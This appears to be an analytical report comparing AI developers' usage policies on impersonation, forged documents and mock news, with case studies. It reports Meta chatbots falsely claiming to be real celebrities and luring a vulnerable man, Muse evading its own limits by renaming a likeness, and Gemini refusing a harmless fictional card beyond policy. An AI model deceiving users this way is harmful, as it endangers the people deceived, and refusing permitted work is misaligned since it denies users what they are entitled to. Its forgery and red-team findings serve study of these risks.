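An impersonation uses the name, face or voice of a particular person or organisation that can object, sue or give permission, whereas a fake review is usually attributed to a customer nobody can trace.

### What the clauses cover

| Text | Covers organisations? | Mentions the dead? | Effect of consent | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disinformation section | Yes | No | Not mentioned | Exempts parody, satire and fiction |
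| Anthropic, deceptive campaigns section | Yes | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the user must intend to mislead |
| OpenAI, ban on impersonation | Not specified | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, likeness clause | Probably not | No | Lifts the ban | Lifts the ban if it prevents confusion |
| Google | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Lifts the ban |
| Meta, Llama policies | No | No | Lifts the ban | Not mentioned |

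Google's and Meta's impersonation clauses protect only individuals, so neither covers a press release that falsely announces a car maker's bankruptcy. But Google also prohibits "other deceptive actions" and Meta prohibits disinformation, so a prankster who published the release to frighten shareholders would still break both companies' rules.

Only Google mentions dead people. Anthropic's phrase "real individuals" doesn't exclude them, and a forged letter from a poet misleads a collector just as much if the poet is dead. OpenAI's likeness clause is harder to apply to them, because it requires the consent of the person shown, which a dead person can't give. Read literally, the clause prohibits every convincing film of a dead actor. It could also be read as allowing heirs to consent, or as covering only the living.

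Meta's clause and OpenAI's likeness clause don't apply if the person being imitated has consented. Google's and Anthropic's clauses don't mention consent, but they apply only if the user intends to mislead, and a letter that its supposed author has approved doesn't usually mislead anyone about its origin. Google also prohibits using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. That rule could cover a cloned voice even if the user labels it as artificial.

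The clauses differ most over a clearly labelled imitation of a living actor who objects to it. Google's impersonation clause allows the imitation because it is labelled, and OpenAI's likeness clause probably does too. Anthropic's exemption applies if the imitation is parody, satire or fiction. Under the Llama policies, a label doesn't replace the actor's consent, so the user would need either a legal right to imitate the actor or an argument that the rule covers only intentional deception.

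### How the wording has changed

OpenAI has changed its wording the most. Its 2023 policy required consent or a clear label for products that simulated a real person. In January 2024 it prohibited impersonating an individual or organisation without consent or legal right. By October 2025 it had shortened this to the single word "impersonation" and had a separate clause on likeness. Both remain in the November 2026 revision, and OpenAI doesn't list either among the changes.

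The shorter wording leaves out two points that were explicit in the 2024 text: that the rule covers organisations, and that consent can make impersonation acceptable. A bank could still fairly argue that "impersonation" covers letters sent in its name, and a speechwriter could argue that the word has never described authorised work. Both arguments are sound, but neither was needed under the 2024 text.

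Anthropic's rules on impersonating real people now also cover pretending to be human. They prohibit tools for "scaled impersonation", which could include software that writes to every customer of a bank in the bank's name. Google's impersonation clause has probably changed little, and Meta's wording on consent is the same for Llama 3 and Llama 4.

### Borrowed styles and borrowed names

None of the impersonation clauses clearly prohibits a user from requesting a sonnet about her cat in the style of Emily Dickinson, which borrows the style without claiming that Dickinson wrote the poem. The user would breach Google's and Anthropic's clauses if she offered the sonnet to a collector as a lost Dickinson manuscript. OpenAI has been stricter about music. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that the company's video app, Sora, blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists, perhaps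 because a song in a singer's style can easily be mistaken for her own recording.

Parody recognisably copies its target. Each developer's policy treats it much as it treats other fiction.

A history teacher might ask a model to answer her pupils as Napoleon. Google and Anthropic don't prohibit this, because the pupils know they aren't talking to him. OpenAI has dropped its 2023 exemption for historical figures, so she has to rely on the current policy's introductory wording about deceiving people. The Llama policies mention only consent, authorisation and legal right. Napoleon can't consent, so her best argument is that the heading limits the rule to intentional deception. A pupil might later copy an invented remark into an essay as something Napoleon said. The model can reduce this risk by telling the class which lines are invented.

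Ghostwriting is different because the named person adopts the words. When a chief executive asks for a draft of a condolence letter, then reads and signs it, the letter is hers. Meta's clause expressly allows this. OpenAI permits help with speeches that a person will deliver, even in political campaigns, where its rules are otherwise strict, so its ban on impersonation presumably allows the same help for a chief executive. Google's and Anthropic's clauses don't apply because nobody is misled about whose letter it is, although Google prohibits deceptively claiming that a human alone wrote AI-generated text.

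An audience can be deceived even when the person imitated has consented. If a singer licenses a chatbot to answer her fans in her name, her permission satisfies Meta's consent clause, but she can't waive Anthropic's requirement that the chatbot disclose that it is an AI.

The clearest breach is a message sent in a real person's name without their knowledge. For example, a tenant might email a letting agent as his landlord, saying that the tenant needn't pay this month's rent. All four developers prohibit this, and it's also fraud. The impersonation rules still apply when nobody loses money, such as when a teenager cancels a classmate's party by writing to the guests in the classmate's name.

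A model often can't distinguish impersonation from ghostwriting. An employee who asks for an email from her manager approving a week's holiday may be drafting it for the manager to send or planning to forge the approval, and the text would be the same in both cases. The model can write it as a draft for the manager to review, which is all an honest employee needs. If the model can also send email, it should first check that the manager has authorised the message, because without that authorisation the model itself would be impersonating the manager.

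### Candidates and election officials

Anthropic prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, campaign, official or election authority. This rule applies even when there is no intention to deceive. A volunteer who learns that a polling station has moved could break it by sending voters an accurate notice designed to look like one from the county clerk. The same notice would be allowed under her own name. Anthropic also prohibits mass automated calls or messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin.

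OpenAI prohibits fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and deceptive synthetic media, and applies these limits to all users, not only official campaigns. It also prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots, so a candidate for mayor can't use its models to run a chatbot that answers voters as her, even though she has consented. Anthropic's current rules appear to allow that chatbot if it tells voters that it is an AI and doesn't mislead them about her policies.

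Google covers the imitation of candidates under its general impersonation clause, which protects individuals, rather than a separate one. Another clause prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes when the user means to deceive. A forged notice from an election office would fall under this second clause, because the office isn't an individual. For Llama, only the general rules against impersonation and disinformation apply.

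### Likenesses in Sora

OpenAI built a detailed consent system for Sora, which it launched on 30 September 2025. According to its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could turn their own face and voice into a "character", decide who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video that included their character, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI tried to block videos of public figures who hadn't made characters of themselves. It originally called the feature "cameo" but renamed it after a company called Cameo obtained a court order, according to ARY News' *OpenAI blocked from using 'Cameo' brand after federal court decision* (2026).

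The dead had much less protection than the living. Michigan Public (2025) reported that people could create fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X without explicit consent. Some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to AFP's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025). After his estate complained, OpenAI blocked videos of him in October. OpenAI defended depictions of historical figures on free speech grounds. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of these videos "never rose to the level of free speech", Fortune (2025) reported.

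The agreement with King's family came on 16 October. Four days later OpenAI announced another with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies, according to Castanet's *Watchdog group Public Citizen demands OpenAI withdraw AI video app Sora*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

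After these changes, living public figures had to opt in to appear in videos, while dead ones could appear unless a representative objected. In late 2025, the children of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Malcolm X condemned videos of their fathers. OpenAI told AFP that families should have ultimate control and that representatives of "recently deceased" people could ask it to exclude those people. According to MacRumors, OpenAI had described the same option in October for dead historical and public figures, without limiting it to recent deaths. The difference could matter to Malcolm X's family, since he died in 1965.

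Public Citizen, a consumer group that asked OpenAI to withdraw the app, objected that the company was responding to the outrage of a very small number of people. "That's all well and good if you're famous," its policy advocate J.B. Branch said, according to Castanet. The criticism fairly describes how OpenAI changed its rules, since an estate or a union can negotiate and most families can't. It applies less to the character system, which at least on paper gave unknown users the same control over their faces as it gave film stars.

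That control weakened in March 2026, when OpenAI let people make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users only had to attest that everyone in the picture had consented. The person shown in a character had chosen to create it, but a vindictive former partner could falsely attest that the person in a photograph had consented. OpenAI evidently saw the risk, because it applied stricter safeguards to these videos and always watermarked them when users shared them.

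OpenAI published those rules on 23 March. The next day it announced it was closing the app, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), and Sora became unavailable on 26 April. Its consent system therefore no longer protects anyone against new videos, but copies that users already posted to TikTok or Facebook can still circulate.

The likeness clause in OpenAI's usage policy remains in force. Guidance from July 2025 let users generate images of many public figures from a written description, and OpenAI offered public figures a form to opt out. Whether that guidance still applies is unconfirmed. If it does, living public figures have to opt out of ChatGPT's images, though Sora was supposed to exclude them unless they opted in.

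### Celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms

In August 2025, reporters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used celebrities' names and faces without permission. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports that users had made many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. Meta described the employee's chatbots as product testing. According to figures the chatbots displayed, users had interacted with the employee's chatbots, including some not based on celebrities, more than 10 million times.

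Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but spokesman Andy Stone said the celebrity characters were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them as parodies. Meta had labelled many of them, but not all. The labels were a weak defence because the chatbots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the chatbots qualified for the legal exception for entirely new work, since they simply used the stars' images.

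Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Her cooperation may have settled the question of consent for the original persona, but it did not protect the man, who still needed to know that no real person would be there to meet him.

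Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity chatbots shortly before Reuters published its findings. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a new version for them, according to Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the company has since restored that access or changed its rule on direct impersonation.

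In July 2026, Meta drew criticism for a feature of its new image generator, Muse Image, that let people create pictures from public Instagram accounts unless the account holders opted out. The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature within days of launch and conceded that it had "missed the mark", as Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* reports. Muse Image itself remained available through WhatsApp and the Meta AI app (Quartz, 2026).

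In November 2026 the news site 404 Media published tests of Meta's Muse assistant by an adult performer and a journalist, who each asked it to play her. Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) recounts that Muse at first set limits on using the performer's identity, then engaged in sexual role-play as a character with a different name but nearly the same appearance. When she objected, Muse agreed that the character was essentially her. The journalist got a similar result from an account that held almost no information about her. Both women were testing their own likenesses, but Muse seems to have had no reliable way of verifying that, so a stranger might well have got the same response.

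These two tests show why a new name isn't enough, but not how often Muse does this. The novelist's invented bank still imitates a real one if she keeps the real bank's logo, address and telephone number. Muse likewise changed the performer's name but kept her face, clothes and a necklace she had worn for years.

The tests also show a limit of rules based on deception. A user who privately asks for such role-play knows that he is talking to a machine, so Google's impersonation clause doesn't cover it, and Anthropic's probably doesn't either. The role-play harms the person whose identity he uses. Other rules cover some of this harm. Anthropic prohibits all erotic chats, Google prohibits sexually explicit content, and OpenAI prohibits non-consensual intimate content. Meta didn't respond to the specific tests. It has said that Muse is for adults and doesn't block legal adult behaviour, but this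 doesn't make clear what Muse does when the adult portrayed has not agreed.

### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

In 2025, Reuters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether chatbots could help with a phishing scam. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, one email invited older people to learn about the Silver Hearts Foundation, a charity that didn't exist. The team chose nine emails generated with five chatbots and tested them on 108 older Americans who had agreed to take part.

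About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked. Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report, lists clicks on two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude, and none on the other four emails. Twelve people are far too few to rank the chatbots, and an email's subject may have mattered more than which chatbot wrote it.

The test showed that chatbots would write emails capable of persuading some older people to click. It didn't show that AI made the scam more effective, because no comparison group received emails written by people. Heiding's study from the previous year, which is better evidence on that point, found that phishing emails from ChatGPT could be as effective as human-written ones at getting university students to click. If the two are equally persuasive, the chatbot's main advantage for a criminal is cost, since it can produce endless variations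 for almost nothing.

The researchers also took no money or bank details, so nobody knows how many of the twelve would have gone on to pay after clicking. It is unconfirmed how the developers replied to the findings or whether anyone has repeated the test with 2026 models.

Impersonation rules alone can't stop phishing. The charity Silver Hearts is invented, so an email in its name impersonates nobody. Anthropic's rule on deceptive campaigns covers fake organisations, but Google's impersonation clause and OpenAI's likeness clause don't. A fraudster who sent the email would still break all three companies' rules against fraud, just as he would if he used a real bank's name.

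## Fabricated identity papers, receipts and records

Unlike a phishing email, which has to persuade its reader, a forged payslip only has to satisfy a clerk checking a loan application against a list of required papers. Of the four developers, only Anthropic is known to have a usage rule written for such documents. Its ban on "falsified documents" covers fake IDs, licences, currency, government documents, and financial or employment records.

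The rule applies regardless of the user's intent and makes no exception for fiction. A spy's false passport made for a film is still a fake ID in the everyday sense, so the rule, read literally, forbids a props department from asking Claude to lay one out, even if the passport never leaves the studio.

### Does "falsified" imply fraud?

The props department's best argument is that a record is falsified only when it misstates something. A payslip for an invented clerk at an invented firm isn't false about anyone, unlike one that doubles a real man's salary. Legal usage mostly supports this view. LegalMatch's *Falsifying Documents*, a guide from a commercial legal directory, describes falsification as "generally part of a bigger scheme, such as tax evasion", and several of its examples involve getting a job or a service dishonestly. One example, which is just the unauthorised use of an official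 letterhead, fits less well.

The text around the rule also supports the case for allowing prop documents. Anthropic placed the rule under a heading about fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, and says the whole policy is meant to prevent "real-world harm".

On the other hand, Anthropic writes an intent condition when it wants one, as in its section on deceptive campaigns, and it left one out here. It also prohibits creating the document, so a user can break the rule before anyone relies on the forgery. Being this strict makes practical sense because a passport good enough to fool a border officer is dangerous whoever commissioned it. Even if it was made for a film, someone could later copy or steal the file.

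On the most sensible reading, whether a prop is allowed depends on what it could be used for. A passport from an invented country can't work as a real passport and could hardly be called falsified. An exact copy of a British passport might work, even if the film-maker means no harm. On this reading, the department is safe as long as it asks for a prop that only has to look real on camera.

### Older and broader rules

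In 2023, before Anthropic had a rule on documents, its bans on fraud and on "any illegal activity" covered forged payslips. The fraud rule in the June 2024 policy required a risk of direct financial or psychological harm. That fits a forged payslip, which can cost a lender money, but perhaps not a teenager's fake ID, since the bar that accepts it may lose nothing. For the fake ID, Anthropic would have had to rely on its general ban on illegal activity. The current clause explicitly names fake IDs.

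It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic added the clause in September 2025 or November 2026. ConductAtlas's summary of the latest changes doesn't mention documents, which suggests the earlier date. This is weak evidence, because a model wrote the summary and nobody checked it.

OpenAI covers forged papers under its general ban on deceit and fraud, and Meta's Llama policies cover them under rules on fraud and intentional deception. These rules would not normally apply to a specimen that everyone knows is a specimen. As written, they are therefore less restrictive for a payroll teacher making a sample payslip than Anthropic's more detailed policy.

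Google's ban on fraud covers the forged payslip, and a fake nursing licence could also break its rule on misleading claims of expertise if the user means to deceive. A separate clause prohibits content that facilitates violations of law, with no mention of intent. This could matter to the props department because some countries restrict reproductions of banknotes or official papers even when nobody plans to pass them off as real. Google might use its discretion to exempt artistic work from its policy, but the law would still apply.

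### Payslips, invoices and passports

A college lecturer might ask for a payslip to use in a payroll course, with gross pay, tax, pension contributions and a net figure that adds up. A man applying for a mortgage could ask for the same fields, but his request can be told apart from hers when he supplies his own name, a real employer and the monthly income the lender requires. A model can give the lecturer everything she needs by inventing the employer and printing "Specimen" across the page, which would make the payslip useless for a mortgage application.

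The mortgage applicant may be telling the truth about his income and only want to recreate a lost March payslip with the correct figures. His version would still mislead the lender by appearing to come from his employer, so it probably counts as falsified. He needs a replacement from the payroll office, and the model can write the email asking for one.

A request for many fake invoices is often safer than a request for one. A programmer testing accounting software might want 1,000 invoices from invented suppliers, including duplicates, wrong totals and a few frauds that the software should catch. Someone else might ask for a single invoice with a real supplier's name, address and logo but a new bank account number. If the supplier's customer pays it, the money goes to whoever controls that account.

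A supplier that has changed banks could also send the second request honestly. A model can reasonably help a business lay out its own invoice, but no policy permits the document if the user has said he wants to collect another company's payment.

Researchers also need synthetic documents. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) describes AIGDoc, a collection of AI-generated document images for training and testing detectors. The researchers removed sensitive personal information, checked the terms of the image services they used and prohibited anyone from using the collection to make deceptive documents. Misuse is still possible, but these precautions give a reviewer much more to assess than a bare statement that the images are for research.

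The passport is harder because a realistic prop and a forgery can look alike. A film usually needs a cover and one page shown for a couple of seconds, while a forger needs the exact dimensions, blank fields for other people's details and the machine-readable lines at the bottom. An editable, print-ready file with all of these is far more than most scenes require. The department can avoid the problem by inventing the country or making the machine-readable lines meaningless.

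### The ChatGPT receipts

Older image generators garbled small print, so they were of little use for forging documents. That changed for many people in spring 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator and users began posting realistic receipts.

For Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), a reporter used ChatGPT to make fake documents. Her first receipt, for two coffees at a Philz Coffee shop, had no logo and an invented address. It looked more believable after more prompting, and ChatGPT added the company's logo when she asked. ChatGPT also produced a document stating that a named person worked as a software engineer at Apple and listing a salary.

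ChatGPT refused to copy a New Jersey driving licence but offered a generic ID template with a fictional name. The reporter found the template unconvincing, though it might have suited a film-maker. The Apple job letter is more worrying because it has no hologram for a lender or landlord to check. These were one reporter's attempts, so they show what ChatGPT would do at least once, but not how often.

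TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* noted that the fakes were often too clean and sometimes contained arithmetic errors. Users could add creases and food stains, and the most effective method seemed to be uploading a real receipt and changing the prices. The uploaded receipt already has the restaurant's layout, so the model doesn't have to generate one.

OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson defended the feature, saying the goal was to give users "as much creative freedom as possible", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Can Make Fake Receipts So Good, They're Dangerous For Shops*. She suggested people could use fake receipts for art, product advertisements and "teaching people about financial literacy". OpenAI also said it monitored image generation, marked its images as AI-made and acted against users who broke its rules.

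OpenAI's defence is sound for a receipt from an invented café, but a budgeting lesson works just as well without Philz's logo or gravy stains. OpenAI could have kept nearly all of the creative freedom and still made the model more cautious about real businesses, particularly when a user uploads a genuine receipt and asks only for a higher total. At that point, however, the researchers and security companies that Axios interviewed had not seen a clear case of fraudsters using images from the new tool.

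### The Indian identity cards

Google introduced Nano Banana Pro, an image model available in its Gemini app, in November 2025. The company advertised "legible text in multiple languages" in *How to use Nano Banana Pro, like a Pro!* (2025). Within about a week, Harveen Singh Chadha, who works at the Indian company Sarvam AI, had used it to make two Indian identity cards for an imaginary man called Twiteerpreet Singh. They were a PAN card, which carries a taxpayer's number, and an Aadhaar card, which carries a national identity number.

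Deccan Herald reported that the cards looked genuine apart from a small Gemini logo in the corner. When the newspaper then asked Gemini for a PAN card for Bruce Wayne, it refused, saying it could not create official documents "even for fictional characters". The newspaper concluded that Google had stopped the app from generating government cards, though it described only one attempt of its own.

That refusal went further than Google's usage policy, since a card for Batman deceives nobody and the policy allows artistic exceptions. Google may reasonably have decided that a model can't distinguish a joke card from a usable one with the name changed. As a result, a props department may satisfy the policy and still be refused a card.

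How dangerous such cards are depends on how they are checked. OECD's *Google's AI Tool Sparks Identity Fraud Fears in India* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, reports warnings from experts and users that the fakes could get past older verification systems. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several families of image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, and found that they could imitate a document's surface but not the structural details that forensic checks rely on. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that would survive such checks.

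Both can be right, because a hotel receptionist glancing at a printed card sees only how it looks, while a bank may check it against official records. Vinogradov's finding is also less reassuring about receipts and payslips, which often have no security features for a forger to get wrong.

### Image models in 2026

The errors that gave away the 2025 receipts are easier to fix now. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviewed the image models available on 1 October 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 lets users correct one part of a picture at a time, so a forger can fix a wrong total without starting again. Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images. A forger could use the same references for a payslip, a job letter and a bank statement, and a loan officer might then wrongly treat the match between the documents as confirmation.

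No one knows how many people do this. Wu and colleagues cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about fabricated company notices and edited identity documents, but caution that public reporting can't show how common misuse is. They also use fraud figures from Entrust, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest. Those figures cover only the checks Entrust ran for its customers.

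*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators on 669 harmful requests each, and they refused 2.45% on average. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, including financial fraud and the forgery of identity papers and credentials, and some asked for false records or evidence. AI agents drafted the requests, and at least four of five human reviewers had to approve each one.

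| Model | Developer | Refusals out of 669 | Refusal rate | Usefulness of the images for the harmful purpose, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 36 | 5.38% | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 24 | 3.59% | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 20 | 2.99% | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Google | 19 | 2.84% | 3.91 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | Google | 18 | 2.69% | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 17 | 2.54% | 4.06 |

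GPT Image 2 refused slightly more often than any other model tested, but this did not make up for its greater capability, because the images it did produce were the most useful for causing harm.

These rates cover every kind of harm, so the rate for documents alone could be higher. But if the requests were spread evenly over the ten kinds of harm, about 67 would concern identity papers and credentials. Even if all 17 of Nano Banana Pro's refusals were among those, it would have refused only about a quarter. Gemini's answer about Bruce Wayne is therefore a poor guide to how Google's models treat forgery in general.

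Three AI models scored the images for usefulness, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300. Nobody presented the images to a lender or a border officer, so a high score means only that a forgery looked usable. The 11 image generators did not include GPT Image 2.5 or any model from Anthropic or Meta. Every request was harmful by design, so the results can't show how often the models wrongly refuse legitimate requests, such as those from a lecturer or a props department.

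A developer could also check each finished image before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues tried this with 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of similar types. Specialised safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images. Another method caught 90.8% when it ran on GPT-5.4. It used separate questions about the image's content, the harm it could do and how its design supported that harm. It also allowed for context that made an image harmless, as the word "Specimen" might on a payslip.

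That method wrongly flagged none of the 200 harmless images, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A developer might accept that rate for passports but not for ordinary invoices.

### How provenance marking works

When OpenAI faced questions about the receipts, it pointed to provenance marking as one of its safeguards. Developers use three main kinds of mark.

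| Mark | Where it is | What can remove it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | On the picture | Cropping or editing | Anyone who knows what it means |
| C2PA metadata | In data attached to the file | Conversion, a screenshot or a platform's processing | Anyone with software that reads it |
| SynthID | In the pixels | Unconfirmed | Anyone with a compatible detector |

C2PA is an industry standard for recording a file's history. The software that makes an image attaches a cryptographically signed statement of how it did so, and programs that later edit the image can add their changes to the record. The signature lets a reader check who issued the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. But the statement is stored in the file's metadata rather than the picture itself, and TechRadar points out that exporting an image without its metadata takes one click.

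Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in a way that people can't see but a detector can recognise. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the mark is more likely than metadata to survive one. How much cropping, compression or reprinting it withstands is unconfirmed. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI now uses both SynthID and C2PA metadata in GPT Image 2.5, so a fake that loses its metadata may still carry the pixel mark.

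The person who receives a document still has to check it for a watermark. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that it could easily crop out Nano Banana Pro's visible watermark, and noted that people who see an image online may lack a tool that detects SynthID, the invisible one. If an employee generates a restaurant receipt and attaches a screenshot of it to an expense claim, nobody will notice the SynthID watermark unless the employer's software scans for it. Deccan Herald observed that an ordinary person would struggle to check a printed identity card for the watermark.

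OpenAI has said it uses internal tools to check whether its products made an image. This helps when an image circulates publicly or an investigator sends it in, but a receipt attached to an expense claim may never reach OpenAI. A forger can also choose software with fewer controls. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, an open-weight model, can edit documents on the user's own computer, where no company monitors the requests.

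An employer that scans a receipt for AI marks and finds none can't rule out fraud. Somebody may have removed the mark or used a model that never added one, or the employee may have photographed a stranger's genuine receipt and claimed the meal as his own. Finding a mark doesn't prove fraud either, because an employee who asks ChatGPT to straighten a photograph of a crumpled but genuine receipt may get back a file marked as AI-made.

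Google bans deceptively claiming that a human alone made AI-generated content. This rule is a poor fit for these cases, because a forged receipt implies that a till printed it. An employee who forges a receipt still breaks the ban on fraud, so the poor fit makes little practical difference.

Wu and colleagues argue that provenance marks can't show whether the transaction a document describes took place, and that important decisions need confirmation from an independent source. The employer can check the receipt in the expense claim against the card payment. A lender can confirm a salary by calling the employer on a number it looked up, rather than the one printed on the payslip. These checks also catch forgeries made with scissors and a photocopier, which never had a provenance mark.

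## Mock news articles and broadcasts

A family who reads a fake news report that the dam upstream has burst may flee before checking it, whereas an employer can check a suspicious receipt against a card payment. Still, many people have honest reasons to ask for a news report about a disaster that never happened.

Satire presents jokes in the form of news, and it works only if readers recognize the joke. A novel may include a newspaper front page about the collapse of a fictional bank. Teachers use false stories to train pupils to spot them. Other people want an article that passes as genuine reporting, perhaps to influence an election or frighten a town.

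Fictional news is safer in a novel than in a film, because readers are unlikely to mistake a clipping in a novel for real news, while anyone can cut a twenty-second bulletin out of a film and post it. Showing an invented channel's name on screen throughout the bulletin protects people who see only the clip better than a disclaimer in the closing credits does.

Media literacy exercises are unusual because pupils must be unsure at first which stories are false. Suppose a teacher asks for ten short local stories, five of them false, for her class to sort. The pupils know that some are false and hear the answers before they leave, so the lesson deceives nobody for long. She should print the answers on the back in case a worksheet leaves the classroom. She should also avoid medical stories. Anthropic prohibits creating "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues"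 and sets no condition about intent, so on a literal reading an invented cure would be the hardest item to defend.

### Falsity, hidden origin and intent

The developers use rules against false content and rules against hiding where content comes from, and sometimes add a condition about intent. If a dam's owner pays a public relations firm to run what looks like an independent local newspaper, and the paper accurately reports that the dam passed its last inspection, the second kind of rule covers the story but the first doesn't.

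| Rule | What triggers it | Could an accurate story breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, information about people, groups or events | Deceptive or misleading content | Only if it misleads, for example by omission |
| Anthropic, fake or imitated outlets | Hidden origin, with intent to mislead | Yes |
| Anthropic, networks of outlets | A concealed common source | Yes |
| Anthropic, information about politics and elections | False or misleading content | Only if it misleads |
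| Anthropic, content that falsely appears to come from a news outlet | False origin | Yes |
| OpenAI, deceit | Deception, which the policy doesn't define | Probably, if the source is fake |
| Google, claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices | Misleading claims, with intent to deceive | Only if it misleads |
| Google, provenance of AI content | A false claim that only a human made it, with intent to deceive | Yes |
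| Meta, Llama policies | Disinformation, under a heading about intentional deception | Probably not |

Rules against hiding who is behind a story matter even when every sentence in it is true. *Tactics of Disinformation*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that people who spread disinformation build networks of fake websites and personas to make their message more believable. Readers give a dam owner's claims less weight than a reporter's, but they can't do so when a fake newspaper hides that the claims come from the owner.

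Google's provenance clause could apply even to some sites whose articles are accurate. For example, a website that attributes AI-written match reports to an invented reporter so that readers will trust them is deceptively claiming human authorship. A site that copied a real newspaper's masthead would come under Google's general ban on "deceptive actions".

The developers also differ on election falsehoods. A story that gives the wrong closing time for the polls to keep people from voting breaches all four developers' rules. A careless story that says a councillor voted for a tax rise when she abstained is harder to classify. Anthropic's rule covers false information about candidates and policies without mentioning intent, while Google's would require an intention to deceive.

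OpenAI prohibits "foreign or domestic election interference" and "demobilization activities", which presumably means discouraging people from voting. Its help article on campaigning adds a rule that applies whether or not the content is true. The article defines campaigning as large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including implied advocacy. A site that used ChatGPT to produce hundreds of flattering but accurate stories about one candidate could therefore breach the policy.

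### How the wording has changed since 2023

Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed false news mainly in one line, which banned "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". A single false article written by one person would hardly count as a campaign, but the heading, "Deceptive or misleading content", was broad enough to cover it.

Anthropic's 2024 policy prohibited misleading information about people, groups, entities, laws and official procedures, but did not list events. A false report of a burst dam that blamed nobody therefore did not fit easily under the misinformation heading, although the rule on fake "media" in the fraud section covered it. The current policy adds "events" to the misinformation list.

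Anthropic also changed the conditions for imitating a newspaper. In 2024 it prohibited impersonating real entities "without consent or legal right". The current rule drops those words and instead exempts clearly disclosed satire. A student magazine that parodies the local paper no longer has to work out whether it has a legal right to, but it must make the parody obvious. Even if the paper agreed to a spoof edition, the students would have to rely on the disclosure, because the rule no longer expressly allows impersonation with consent.

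Anthropic has renamed the section it called "Do Not Spread Misinformation" in 2024 to "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation". Under the definitions CISA uses, misinformation is false but not meant to cause harm, while disinformation is deliberately created to mislead, harm or manipulate. The new heading suggests that the section doesn't cover honest mistakes, but the individual rules contain no explicit exception for them, and the health rule still covers information that is merely false.

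An early OpenAI list of disallowed uses, which survives in an unofficial copy, included "Fraudulent or deceptive activity". OpenAI's January 2024 policy banned disinformation and misinformation by name, but by November 2025 OpenAI had replaced those words with the present, more general wording on deceit and election interference. An invented story meant to fool readers is still deceit. The change probably matters most to people who spread falsehoods they believe, because "misinformation" arguably covered them and "deceit" doesn't.

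Meta's Llama policies still prohibit disinformation. Neither Meta nor Google has a rule specifically about fake news outlets for its AI models.

### Seeding search engines and chatbots

If a chatbot searches the web and finds six apparently unrelated sites that describe a dam as safe, it may present their agreement as corroboration, even if one firm wrote all six. Anthropic's November 2026 policy prohibits manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on by "seeding them with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence".

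This clause doesn't require anything to be false, so the six sites breach it even if the dam is safe. A dam owner who publishes wishful claims on his own company blog doesn't breach it, because readers and chatbots can identify whose blog it is, though he may breach the rule on misleading information. The clause has no "in order to" condition, but "manipulate" implies a purpose, so a woman who writes for two village newsletters and forgets to mention it in either isn't manipulating a search engine.

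"Authorship" is the least clear of the three terms. Anthropic gives a network of sites as an example rather than a requirement, so a single site with an invented expert might be enough. An editor who puts her own name on a council report that Claude wrote has arguably misstated who wrote it, but she hasn't hidden who is responsible for it, so it would be hard to call this manipulation.

Anthropic's announcement explains the clause's purpose well enough by describing the wider section as covering "efforts to obscure who is behind a message" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, 2026).

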